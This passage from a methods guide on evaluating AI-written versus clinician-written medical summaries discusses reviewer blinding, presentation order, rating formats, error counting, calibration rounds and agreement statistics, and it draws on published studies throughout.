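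Balancing stops the position effect from favouring either author, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments with AI judges, explains that a judge that always takes the first text gives each author exactly half the wins, however good the texts are. In the example, if 16% of choices went automatically to whichever summary came first, the AI would have won 50 of the remaining 84 choices in each hundred, or 59.5%, slightly more than the balanced 58%. The effect was much stronger in the AI judges. In the median run, position decided 40% of items, which is enough to make a true 70% preference look like 62%.

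Human judges seem much less affected by position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and preferred the second in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second response won 53.3% of the decided tasks, a position effect of about 3 points at most. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the true effect is smaller.

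*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined two sets of human choices between responses shown in random order. People picked the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges leaned towards it, one of them in more than 60% of cases. Neither set of human choices came from experts reading summaries, and a tired doctor comparing two long documents may behave differently. Still, an 8-point order effect would be surprising in a human study, and a reason to check the display for faults.

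### Side by side or apart

Showing the two summaries side by side makes small differences visible. A reviewer who sees that one summary mentions a penicillin allergy will immediately notice that the other doesn't. Wang and colleagues' annotators compared responses in pairs and also scored each one for helpfulness. When two responses had the same score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

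The same contrast helps a reviewer tell which summary is AI-written. If every pair has one AI-written and one human-written summary, a reviewer who recognises either one knows the source of both. A reviewer who is unsure about each summary alone may be fairly sure after seeing them together.

Separating the versions weakens that clue. Hack and colleagues spread the four abstracts of each study through a sequence of 60, so that reviewers never read two versions in a row. But all eight urologists read the same sequence, so the team could not separate the effect of an abstract's position from that of the abstract itself. A different random sequence for each reviewer would have solved this, though reviewers would still have learned a study's findings from the first version and read the later ones with that knowledge.

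Ágústsdóttir and colleagues went further and assigned single summaries to assessors at random, without pairing them or balancing the number of AI-written and human-written ones. They wanted to keep assessors from predicting what came next, and accepted that someone might get five AI-written summaries in a row. The drawback is that assessors with few texts can get an uneven mix. Someone who draws six summaries at random from 18 of each kind has about an 18% chance of getting five or six of the same kind. If that person marks harshly, most of the harsh marks go to that kind.

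Rating human and machine texts separately can also hide a real difference, because reviewers lose their point of comparison. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that Karpinska and colleagues earlier found that crowd workers showed no preference for human stories when they rated them separately from machine stories. English teachers preferred the human stories even when rating them separately. The machine stories in the 2023 paper came from GPT-2, a very weak model by present standards, so the difference between them and the human stories was large.

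Side-by-side display is the better default for a study whose main result is a win rate, because reviewers need to see both summaries to choose between them. Separate display suits a study that mainly collects ratings, or one where the greater concern is that reviewers will recognize whether a human or an AI wrote a summary.

### Which reviewer sees which pair

However the two summaries of a source document are displayed, the same person should judge both. A strict reviewer then marks both down, and the strictness cancels out when they are compared. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends this grouping, along with equal workloads, so that no one rater's taste dominates the result. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the same three annotators likewise judged every translation of a given document.

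The right number of reviewers for each pair is less obvious. Golchini and colleagues assigned one reviewer to each case, which covers the most patients for the effort but provides no measure of agreement between reviewers. In their statistical model, reviewers' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80 points on the five-point scale, about as much as the AI's lead on accuracy. Pairing protects the comparison from these differences because the same reviewer scores both summaries.

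Suppose a team has 120 readings to assign, the AI and human summaries are about equally good, and two reviewers of the same pair agree 70% of the time. With one reading for each of 120 pairs, the win rate's margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With three readings for each of 40 pairs, it grows to about 12, because the second and third readings partly repeat the first. This is why *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends one rating per item when the total number of ratings is fixed.

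A compromise is to use 100 pairs and have a second reviewer read 20 of them. That uses the same 120 readings and gives a very rough estimate of agreement, since 70% agreement on 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 20 points.

When every reviewer reads every text, as in the urology study, researchers can separate a reviewer's habits from the merits of a text. However, this limits the number of source documents to what one reviewer has time to read. The eight urologists made 480 judgements, but these covered only 15 studies.

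GDPval shows how much time repeated readings take when the work is long. Experts in the relevant occupation received the original request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks, and three different people graded each output, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was seeing the task for the first time.

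Using three outputs reduces the effect of an unusually good or bad one, and using three graders reduces the effect of one person's taste, which matters when graders agree only 71% of the time. But all nine comparisons for a task use the same human work, so if that work happened to be poor, the model had an advantage in every one.

### Keeping authors away from their own summaries

People who write summaries for a study are often the best qualified to review them, and teams short of experts have the same people do both. However, they should not review pairs that contain their own summaries. Authors recognise their own sentences at once, so the comparison isn't blinded for them, and they have a stake in the result. Even a scrupulous author will find their own summary unusually clear, because they know what they meant.

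Chakrabarty and Dhillon had 28 writers who also served as judges, and none judged their own work. Shemtob and colleagues had seven doctors write both the simulated patient records and the summaries. Each record then went to three doctors chosen at random from those who had written neither the record nor its summary. A doctor who wrote a record knows things about the invented patient that are not in it, and might fault a summary for leaving them out.

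Reviewers can still have a stake in the results under these rules. In Si and colleagues' study, 24 of the 79 reviewers had also submitted ideas, and the five ideas with the best review scores each won $1,000. Nobody scored their own idea, but those 24 could improve their chances of winning by marking down the ideas they reviewed. If they couldn't tell human ideas from AI ones, this would lower the scores of both equally. It is safer to pay writers a flat fee, or to hire reviewers who haven't written anything for the study.

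For routine summaries, the equivalent precaution is to check whether any reviewer was on the treating team, because someone who looked after the patient may recognise the case even if a colleague wrote the note.

### Whether to tell reviewers that AI is involved

The argument for not telling reviewers that a study involves AI is that they will read the summaries much as they read any others at work. If they know, some will look for telltale phrases of AI writing instead of judging which summary would help a patient.

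The argument against hiding the use of AI from reviewers is that they should be able to give informed consent. They are giving time and professional judgement to a study that may help automate part of their job, and many would want to know that before agreeing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not tell their judges which texts were AI-written during the study, because they expected the knowledge to bias them. Some weeks later they interviewed 21 of the 28 writers who had served as judges, and these writers learned that they had preferred AI-written passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise.

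Not telling reviewers that a model wrote some of the summaries may no longer do much to keep their judgement natural. A doctor who receives two unlabelled summaries of the same record in 2026 will probably suspect that a model wrote one of them. Some reviewers will suspect it and others won't, which adds a difference between reviewers that the team can't see. Asking reviewers after each pair who wrote the summaries also alerts them to the possibility from the second pair onwards.

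It therefore seems better to tell every reviewer, before they consent, that AI wrote some of the summaries, that they will learn which ones after the scoring, and that their task is to choose the more useful summary. The team can also mix in a few pairs with two human-written summaries and tell reviewers that such pairs exist. A reviewer who recognises one summary as human-written then can't conclude that AI wrote the other. Ten such pairs added to 100 ordinary ones would take up about 9% of the reading time.

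## What reviewers are asked to judge

Two reasonable review forms can give different results for the same summaries. In Golchini and colleagues' emergency-department study, the AI system led by a large margin on accuracy ratings, 0.78 points on a five-point scale. Its lead on preference was much less clear. Reviewers preferred its summary in 50 pairs and the human-written one in 38, so its true share of the decided pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 67%.

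One possible reason is that only the ratings reflect how much worse a summary is. A few physician-written sentences with serious errors would lower the physicians' average rating a lot but lose them only a few pairs. The reviewers may also have based their choices partly on something the rating scales didn't measure.

### Six response formats

| Format | What it measures well | What it hides | Cost in expert time |
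|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: A or B | Small differences | Whether the reviewer cared which one won | Reading the pair, then a few seconds |
| Choice with a tie option | How often reviewers see a difference worth reporting | Slight preferences that cautious reviewers record as ties | The same |
| Graded preference: slightly or much better | The size of the gap | The reason for it | Slightly more |
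| Separate ratings of each summary | Which qualities differ, and whether either summary is good enough | Small differences, especially if most scores are near the top | A few more questions per summary |
| Ranking of several summaries | How several AI systems compare with the same human text | The size of the gaps | Reading every summary in the set |
| Counted errors | What is wrong, and how often | Style and emphasis, and also severity unless reviewers grade it | By far the most, because reviewers have to check the source document |

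Forced choice gets an answer for every pair, which helps in a small study, but some of those answers mean very little. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the AI-written summary is clearly better in 25, the human-written one is clearly better in 15, and the two are equally good in the other 60. With a tie option, reviewers can report those 60 as ties. Without one, they have to pick a winner each time. If smoother prose leads them to pick the AI summary in 40 of those pairs, the study will report a 65% win rate for AI, and most readers will imagine a bigger difference than the reviewers saw in a typical pair.

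A tie option has a different weakness, because authors can count the ties in favor of either side. Stanford HAI's *AI Can Outperform Humans Writing Medical Summaries* describes a blind test in which ten physicians compared AI-written summaries with those of medical experts. Golchini and colleagues cite the result as AI summaries being equivalent or superior in 81% of cases. Ties accounted for 45 percentage points of that figure, so the AI systems won outright in 36% of cases and the experts in 19%. Counted the same way, the experts' summaries were equivalent or superior in 64% of cases.

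Neither kind of choice records how much better the preferred summary was. An AI system with a 60% win rate over 100 pairs could have won 60 narrowly because it writes more smoothly and lost 40 badly because it left out drug allergies. A graded preference would show the difference, although reviewers may differ in what they call "much better" or "slightly better".

Choices seem to be a little more consistent than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had groups of five annotators judge images both ways, then converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated image as the winner. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.306 for the converted ratings and 0.373 for the direct choices. But a choice can't show that both summaries were bad, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to adopt a tool. Another way to find out is to measure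 how much editing each summary needs, as *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* did with ten trainee doctors working under time limits.

Choosing is quicker than rating for pictures, but not necessarily for text. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took about 14 seconds to choose between abstract artworks and 25 seconds to rate one. In a similar test with image captions, reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), choosing was not significantly quicker because participants had to read two captions instead of one.

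The source document takes far longer to read than either summary. At 240 words a minute, the 5,600-word packet of notes in the emergency-department study takes about 23 minutes. Once a physician has read it, a few extra ratings take almost no time, so recording only which summary the physician prefers wastes most of that reading.

### A mixed form: ten headache specialists

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026) combined several of these formats. Ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of the research on one clinical question. For each question, the team also produced three AI-written summaries in early 2025, using a system that searches PubMed, an index of medical papers. One summary used Anthropic's Sonnet, one OpenAI's GPT-4o and one Meta's Llama 3.1. Each specialist then reviewed all four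 summaries for each of five questions that other specialists had written about, which gave 50 sets of reviews.

Every summary started with 10 points each for correctness, completeness and conciseness, and lost a point for each flaw of a listed type, such as a fabricated citation, a missing key reference or repeated information. Reviewers also rated usefulness from 1 to 10, ranked the four summaries by preference, guessed which one a person had written, and added comments. These were the average scores:

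| Quality | Specialist | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Reviewers ranked the specialist's summary first in 26 of the 50 sets. That is about twice what chance would give with four candidates, but it isn't a 52% pairwise win rate, because three AI systems shared the other 24 first places. The full ranking is more informative. The specialists' summaries averaged 3.1, where 4 appears to mean first place, so on average each beat about 2.1 of its three rivals, or 70%. Sonnet's average of 2.68 means it beat 56% of its rivals. Neither average shows how often the specialist beat Sonnet, which most readers would want to know. A study that uses rankings should publish the result for each pair of authors.

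Scores based on counting flaws differed by only half a point out of 30 between the specialists and Sonnet across the three categories. The gap in usefulness was larger, 0.8 points out of 10, although that could still be chance (p = 0.057). In their comments, reviewers valued authoritative references, clinical judgement and an author who interpreted the evidence instead of quoting it, which the list of flaws seems to have missed. One reviewer wrote that "the metrics only get you so far". The scheme also deducted one point each for a repeated fact and a fabricated citation, which no clinician would consider equally serious.

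The separate usefulness rating was also worth having because a reviewer can believe a person wrote one summary and still judge another more useful. The evidence is a single comment, in which a reviewer correctly picked summary B as the human-written one but thought that summary D, by GPT-4o, "was perhaps more useful as it gave dosing ranges". If reviewers had judged only which summary seemed more expert, this reviewer might have chosen B.

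The team told reviewers to expect about five hours' work each, but judging in this much detail took them over 12 hours each, or about 36 minutes per summary. Lozano and colleagues say the total of more than 120 hours is why a larger sample wasn't feasible. They learned a lot about ten questions, but a shorter form would have let them cover more.

### How a total can hide a difference

In the Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, two clinicians rated each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and the researchers added the three scores. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI-written and the physician-written summaries, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI-written ones.

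The total hid the difference partly because a high score for one quality can offset a low score for another. The AI-written summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, so the AI gained points for conciseness and lost them for completeness. For example, an AI-written summary that omits the plan for the patient's care might score 3 for completeness and 5 for everything else. A physician's long-winded summary might score 3 for conciseness and 5 for everything else. Both total 13, but a family doctor can skim the long summary and can't learn the care plan from the one that omits it.

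A few very bad summaries also have little effect on a median. Twenty of the AI-written summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these left out the course of the illness in hospital, and nine left out the management plan. If nine summaries out of 292 fell from 14 points to 6, the median would stay at 14 and the average would drop by only a quarter of a point.

The trust question was more direct: "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" Both reviewers said no to nine of the AI-written summaries and to none of the physicians'. Counting each answer separately, reviewers did not trust the AI-written summaries in 52 cases and the physicians' in 13.

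The researchers acknowledge that authorship cues may explain some of that gap, and the trust question had no scoring guide to help rule this out. The form could have asked reviewers who answered "no" to name the passage that caused their distrust. Still, if the study had published only the totals, a hospital would not have learned from it that reviewers were four times as likely to distrust the AI-written summaries.

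### Counting errors and grading harm

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues collected error counts as well as ratings and preferences for 100 hospital stays. Two hospital doctors checked both summaries of each stay against all the earlier notes. They sorted errors into omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations (invented statements), and graded each error by the harm it could do, from 0 (none) through 4 (permanent harm) to 7 (death). A third person merged the errors that both doctors had found and averaged their grades.

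| Measure | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm of the summary as a whole (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Errors by the AI system and by human writers were equally harmful on average, but the AI system made 60% more errors, and reviewers judged its summaries more than twice as harmful overall. Both overall harm scores were still below 1, the grade for inconvenience or brief distress. Omissions were the most common and most harmful errors.

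The overall quality ratings were nearly the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI system and 3.77 for the physicians. Reviewers found the AI-written summaries more concise and coherent, which presumably made up for the missing details, much as in the Dutch totals.

The published article says that reviewers preferred the two kinds of summary equally, but the counts in the preprint don't really support that. Reviewers preferred the physician's summary 195 times and the AI's 143 times, and had no preference 62 times. Williams and colleagues report a chi-square statistic of 5.2 with a p-value of 0.27 as evidence of equality. Recalculating from the counts gives exactly those values for a different test, of whether the panel's hospital, family and nursing-facility doctors differed in their preferences.

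If all 338 decided choices were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 195 to 143 only about one time in 200. Four doctors judged each pair, so the choices were not independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, but it leans towards the physicians.

### Why reviewers need the source document

The Dutch reviewers, who did not have the patients' records, reported no hallucinations in 292 AI-written summaries. The hospital doctors in Williams and colleagues' study had all the notes and found about one hallucination for every four AI-written summaries. The studies used different models and hospitals, but a reviewer without the record has little chance of catching a false statement that sounds plausible. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives an example in which an AI-written summary described a patient's narrowed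 heart valve as severe when it was moderate. A reviewer would need the record to catch this error because either word makes sense in the sentence.

The Dutch researchers defend having reviewers judge discharge summaries without the full record by pointing out that family doctors also read them that way. That is a good reason to ask such readers whether a summary is clear and useful, but it doesn't make their scores for correctness informative.

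Omissions are even harder to find than false statements, because there is nothing on the page to check. A side-by-side display doesn't help when both summaries leave out the same fact. In the same chart-review study, physicians who commented on AI-written summaries reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

In Williams and colleagues' study, checking the source may also have changed preferences. The hospital doctors, who had checked both summaries for errors, preferred the physician's summary by 104 to 64, while the nursing-facility doctors, who had not, split 52 to 51. But the family doctors, who also hadn't checked, preferred the physician's summary by 39 to 28, and differences this large between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

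Reviewers who check summaries against the source document may still penalise physicians for including information that the notes lack, and this problem can be very large in discharge summaries. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to split 200 physicians' discharge summaries into single facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8% of them, compared with about 65% of the facts in summaries by two AI models. Much of the unsupported information from physicians may be correct, such as a follow-up plan made on the last day.

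Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "hallucinations" in the physicians' summaries may have been new information. The reviewers' form should therefore have separate boxes for statements that the source contradicts and statements that it neither supports nor contradicts.

Reviewers also need enough time. The physicians in Golchini and colleagues' study each completed up to ten cases in a single sitting. Reading ten full packets would take nearly four hours, so some of them probably skimmed. Checking every statement takes even longer. In Dua and colleagues' study, the physicians' discharge summaries contained about 168 facts each and one model's contained about 52, so checking a single pair at 20 seconds per fact would take over an hour.

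It takes less work to have a clinician read the source document before seeing either summary and list perhaps ten facts that any good summary must contain. Reviewers can then check which of these facts each summary includes. This catches the most important omissions, including those common to both summaries, but someone still has to look for false statements.

### Marking errors before choosing

If a reviewer picks the better summary before looking for errors, the choice can influence the search. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers some AI-written answers that belonged to a different question. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their bad overall impression seems to have affected how they marked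 errors. Similarly, a reviewer who has just chosen summary B may look harder for faults in A.

Marking errors first also changes the overall judgment. Workers who had checked a text for errors gave it an overall score that followed those errors more closely than the scores from a separate group who had only rated quality. This is mostly welcome in a study of clinical documents, since a wrong dose should affect the choice. But the list of errors on the form then influences which summary wins, so the result no longer shows which one a doctor would prefer on an ordinary reading.

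Using different people for the two tasks avoids both effects. Hosking and colleagues did this by barring anyone who marked errors from the group that gave only overall scores. The overall scores were a poor substitute for error marking because they fell much less for a factual error than for a refusal to answer. A study in which reviewers only pick a favourite can therefore miss the most important errors.

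Reviewers who mark errors have to be able to find them. In one study, researchers checked a sample of ordinary AI answers and found factual errors in 20.3%, while crowd workers had found them in 4.3%. When the researchers told the models to write with authority, they found errors in 24.6% of the answers, and the workers found them in only 2.2%. Clinicians with the source document should do much better than crowd workers, but a confident tone could still make them less likely to check.

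How much work error marking adds depends on how much checking it requires. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked particular passages. They had already read both answers carefully, and they didn't need to look anything up to mark a passage they disliked. Hosking and colleagues paid annotators who marked errors, and had to check facts online to do so, twice as much per pair as those who gave only overall scores.

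If the same reviewers have to do everything, they should read the source document, rate each summary and mark its errors, and only then see the two side by side and choose. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), participants similarly rated each chart alone before comparing the pair, with "equal" as an option. A team with more money can have one group choose without a list of errors and a second group check a random sample of the same pairs against the source.

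## Choosing reviewers and calibrating them in pilot rounds

Both the people who write summaries and the people who use them can claim to be experts, but they may want different things. For example, a radiologist ends a scan report with an impression, a few lines telling the referring doctor what matters in the findings. Another radiologist can best judge whether the impression follows from the findings, while the cancer doctor who ordered the scan can best judge whether it helps with the next decision.

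### Writers of summaries and users of them

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) asked both groups in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*. They took 200 CT reports from a Florida cancer centre and collected three impressions for each: the original radiologist's, one by GPT-4.1, and one by a custom model from Rad AI, a company that employs some of the paper's authors. Rad AI had trained the model on two to five years of reports by the same radiologists.

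Ten clinicians, blinded to the source, picked a favourite in each case. Four were the radiologists who had written the originals, three were other radiologists and three were oncologists. The published differences between the options work out to these shares of first choices:

| Reviewers | Original radiologist | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists judging their own cases | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
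| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the original radiologists' and 34 for the custom model's. For conciseness, the independent radiologists gave GPT-4.1's impressions an average of 1.36 out of 3 and the originals 2.72. The oncologists found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer than the others but no more or less useful. Radiologists alone would therefore have ruled GPT-4.1 out, while oncologists alone would have seen little difference between the three.

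Pooling the groups would have hidden this difference. Reviewers ranked GPT-4.1 first in 18% of all 680 choices, but that figure does not represent any of the three groups. A team that recruits both writers and users should analyse them separately and decide before scoring which group answers the main question.

Each of the two groups had only three reviewers, so one person's taste makes up a third of that group's result. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge this, and three oncologists at one hospital can't represent oncologists in general. But radiologists and oncologists differed so much over GPT-4.1 that a team planning a similar study would be unwise to assume either group can substitute for the other.

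The four original radiologists judged their own work at least six months after the last report. They favoured their own impressions over the custom model's by nine points, while the other radiologists favoured the two equally. The nine-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07) or to the original radiologists' partiality to their own work.

The choice of experts depends on whether the team wants to make a claim about accuracy or usefulness. Phadke and colleagues divided their rating form accordingly. Radiologists rated completeness, correctness and conciseness, oncologists rated clarity and clinical utility, and all reviewers rated possible harm and chose a favourite.

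Junior reviewers are easier to recruit than senior ones. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a blinded evaluation of lower-back MRI reports, a board-certified radiologist and two trainees all rated the radiologist-written reports well above the AI-written ones, so the trainees alone would have given the same answer. But the difference was easy to see, since the board-certified radiologist's median score for the impression was 4 for the human-written reports and 2 for the AI-written ones. Trainees might be worse at catching a single wrong word in an otherwise good summary.

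People with no training in the field are a poor substitute for expert reviewers. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, December 2025) describes a test in which two people without medical education jointly picked the better of two medical summaries or declared a tie. They matched the verdict of a panel of four medical experts in 38% of pairs, while guessing among the three answers would match in about 33%. They judged only the shorter and simpler texts because they had trouble spotting factual errors in the long ones.

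### A calibration round, step by step

Even well-chosen experts may interpret the same form differently. For example, one might call a summary "complete" only if it includes everything in the record, while another might only require what the next doctor needs. A calibration round is meant to find such differences before they affect the data.

1. The team draws practice pairs at random from the same pool as the study's own pairs and bars them from the main data. Reviewers are going to discuss these pairs, so their later verdicts on them would not be independent.
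2. Each reviewer scores every practice pair alone, blinded, on the real form. If they talk first, the most senior person's opinion tends to become everyone's.
3. Someone outside the panel calculates agreement for each question separately, because reviewers may agree about accuracy and disagree about usefulness.
4. The reviewers meet to go through the pairs they split on, and each explains their answer. Whoever chairs the meeting stops any talk about which summary the AI wrote, and nobody opens the allocation key for the practice pairs. A remark like "B is the machine, look at the headings" would teach the whole panel an authorship cue.
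5. The team rewrites the criteria that caused confusion.
6. The reviewers score a second set of pairs that they haven't seen. On the old ones they would partly be remembering the discussion.
7. The team applies a rule that it wrote down before the first round. For example, the study starts if two reviewers agree on at least 14 of 20 new pairs. If they don't, they get one more round, after which the study starts anyway and the team publishes the agreement it got.

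In the meeting, some disagreements turn out to come from mistakes, such as overlooking a drug allergy in the record. Others come from an unclear criterion, which the team can fix. But two reviewers may notice the same facts, read the criterion the same way, and still prefer different summaries. The chair should not try to resolve these disagreements, because the study is meant to measure reviewers' preferences.

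Agreement on 14 out of 20 pairs is a weaker test than it looks. Two reviewers who would agree on 60% of pairs in the long run have a 25% chance of passing by luck, and two who would agree on 80% have a 9% chance of failing. Over three rounds, the weaker two have a 58% chance of passing at least once, even if their underlying agreement doesn't improve, so the rule has to limit the number of rounds.

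Calibration also takes a lot of time when the source documents are long. The packets in the emergency-department study take about 23 minutes to read, so 20 practice pairs would take each reviewer nearly eight hours, and a second round would double that. Most teams with records of that length will manage five or ten pairs, which is enough to find an unclear criterion but gives only a very rough estimate of agreement.

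Phadke and colleagues deliberately skipped training and calibration because they wanted clinicians' ordinary opinions and worried that instructions would bias them. This is reasonable when reviewers are choosing a favourite, because a hospital won't train every oncologist before sending out impressions. It is less convincing for ratings of correctness, where reviewers who define the word differently are judging different things. A team can calibrate reviewers on the factual questions but not on the preference question.

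### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two reviewers give the same answer. For the graders in GDPval, for example, it was 71%. It is easy to understand, but it includes luck, since two people tossing coins also agree half the time. The other common measures subtract the luck with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

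A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative number means less agreement than chance would produce. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

- **Cohen's kappa** compares two reviewers. It takes how often each of them gives each answer, and asks how often they would match if they gave those answers at random.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** pools the answers of any number of reviewers before estimating chance. It copes with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.
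- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that reviewers guess only on hard items, and that when nearly all the answers are the same there can't be many hard items.

These assumptions can lead to very different numbers. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 pairs, without ties:

| | Reviewer 2 prefers AI | Reviewer 2 prefers human |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 prefers AI** | 82 | 8 |
| **Reviewer 1 prefers human** | 8 | 2 |

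The two reviewers agree on 84 of 100 pairs. Each prefers the AI-written summary 90% of the time, so two people choosing at random at that rate would both pick the AI-written summary in 81% of pairs and both pick the human-written one in 1%. Chance agreement for kappa is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. Gwet's formula for two answer options puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ 0.82, or about 0.80. On the usual scales, this kappa is poor and this AC1 is good.

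Kappa is low because it discounts as chance the agreement that results from both reviewers generally preferring the AI's summaries. Only agreement about which pairs are exceptions raises it, and the reviewers rarely agreed on those. At least one of them preferred the human-written summary in 18 pairs, but both did in only two. AC1 is high because it counts agreement that results from the general preference as real.

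The labels make a difference too. Suppose the AI-written summary was A in half of each of the four groups of pairs, and the analyst works with the letters because the key is still sealed. (Each letter stays with its text, even if one reviewer saw the pair in reverse order.) Both reviewers then chose A in 42 pairs and both chose B in 42, and they split 8 and 8. Not one answer has changed, but these are the results:

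| Measure | Answers recorded as AI or human | Answers recorded as A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

When the letters are random, a shared preference for the AI's summaries doesn't help anyone guess whether the other reviewer chose A or B, so kappa counts the resulting agreement as real. In a calibration round the team has to use the letters anyway. Readers can't easily interpret a published kappa unless they know which labels were used to calculate it. The simplest remedy is to print the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

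With this kind of agreement, a hospital can be fairly comfortable using these two reviewers to find out whether its doctors prefer the AI's summaries or other doctors' summaries overall. But it would have almost no evidence about which patients the AI does worse on than a doctor.

The same arithmetic affects the agreement figures in the radiology study. Two oncologists rated 40 cases and two independent radiologists rated another 40, and Phadke and colleagues calculated alpha for each question. For the radiologists it was 0.67 for conciseness and 0.03 for correctness. The average correctness ratings were between 2.80 and 2.88 out of 3, so nearly everything got top marks, leaving very little variation from which to calculate alpha. Conciseness ratings varied more because both radiologists scored GPT-4.1's long impressions far below the others. Phadke and colleagues think low values like the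 one for correctness reflect legitimate differences in clinical judgement, and some of them probably do.

Alpha for the favourite impression was 0.03 for the radiologists and 0.29 for the oncologists. Given each group's overall shares, this means that two radiologists picked the same favourite about 41% of the time and two oncologists about 53%, compared with roughly 39% and 34% by chance. These figures are rough because there were only 40 cases per group (the interval for the oncologists' alpha runs from 0.05 to 0.50). Still, the oncologists don't seem to have been indifferent, even though they were evenly split overall. They partly agreed on which impression suited which patient, which a win rate doesn't measure.

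### Selecting reviewers for agreement

Some teams go further than calibration and keep only the reviewers who agree. Liu and colleagues, whose reviewers preferred human-written summaries to those of five recent models, describe such a procedure. They recruited five experts with doctorates, one for each dataset. Each expert scored 20 seed items, each a document with six summaries, on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

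Crowd workers who wanted to take part then scored the same 20 items. They already needed a university degree, strong language skills and an approval rate of at least 85% on earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues admitted those whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's on every one of the four qualities. Of the 787 who tried, 167 passed. (A correlation shows whether two people's scores rise and fall together, so someone who always marked a point lower than the expert could still pass.)

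Three workers judged each document in the main study. The team calculated alpha after every 20 documents and reminded workers of the criteria whenever it fell below 0.70. The team excluded workers from the analysis if their correlation with the other workers fell below 0.60. The published alphas, calculated after these exclusions, range from 0.70 to 0.84.

It makes sense to test anonymous workers before they review summaries. Those who answer at random pull every win rate towards 50% and can hide a real difference. Even conscientious workers may not be able to judge a legal summary, and a test shows this more reliably than their own description of their skills.

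One objection to the test is that it measures agreement with one person. If the expert on novels cares more about plot than style, the screen will favour workers who do too. For EU legislation, one expert in EU law set the standard for a dataset in 24 languages, and the rules allowed experts to use translation tools, which are little help in judging how well a Hungarian summary reads. The published alphas also partly reflect the screening, because they describe only the workers who remained after it. A new group of equally qualified readers would probably agree less.

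An invented example shows how much the choice of reviewers can change a result. Ten reviewers judge pairs in which the AI-written summary is always the shorter one. Seven of them prefer full summaries and choose the human-written one 80% of the time, while three prefer short summaries and choose the AI-written one 80% of the time. The AI-written summaries win 38% of comparisons, and two reviewers picked at random agree on about 51% of pairs.

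If the team excludes the three reviewers who agree least with the rest, agreement rises to 68% and the AI's win rate falls to 20%. The study then looks more reliable, even though the reviewers' judgments haven't improved. If three in ten doctors really do prefer short summaries, the win rate of 38% before the exclusion was correct.

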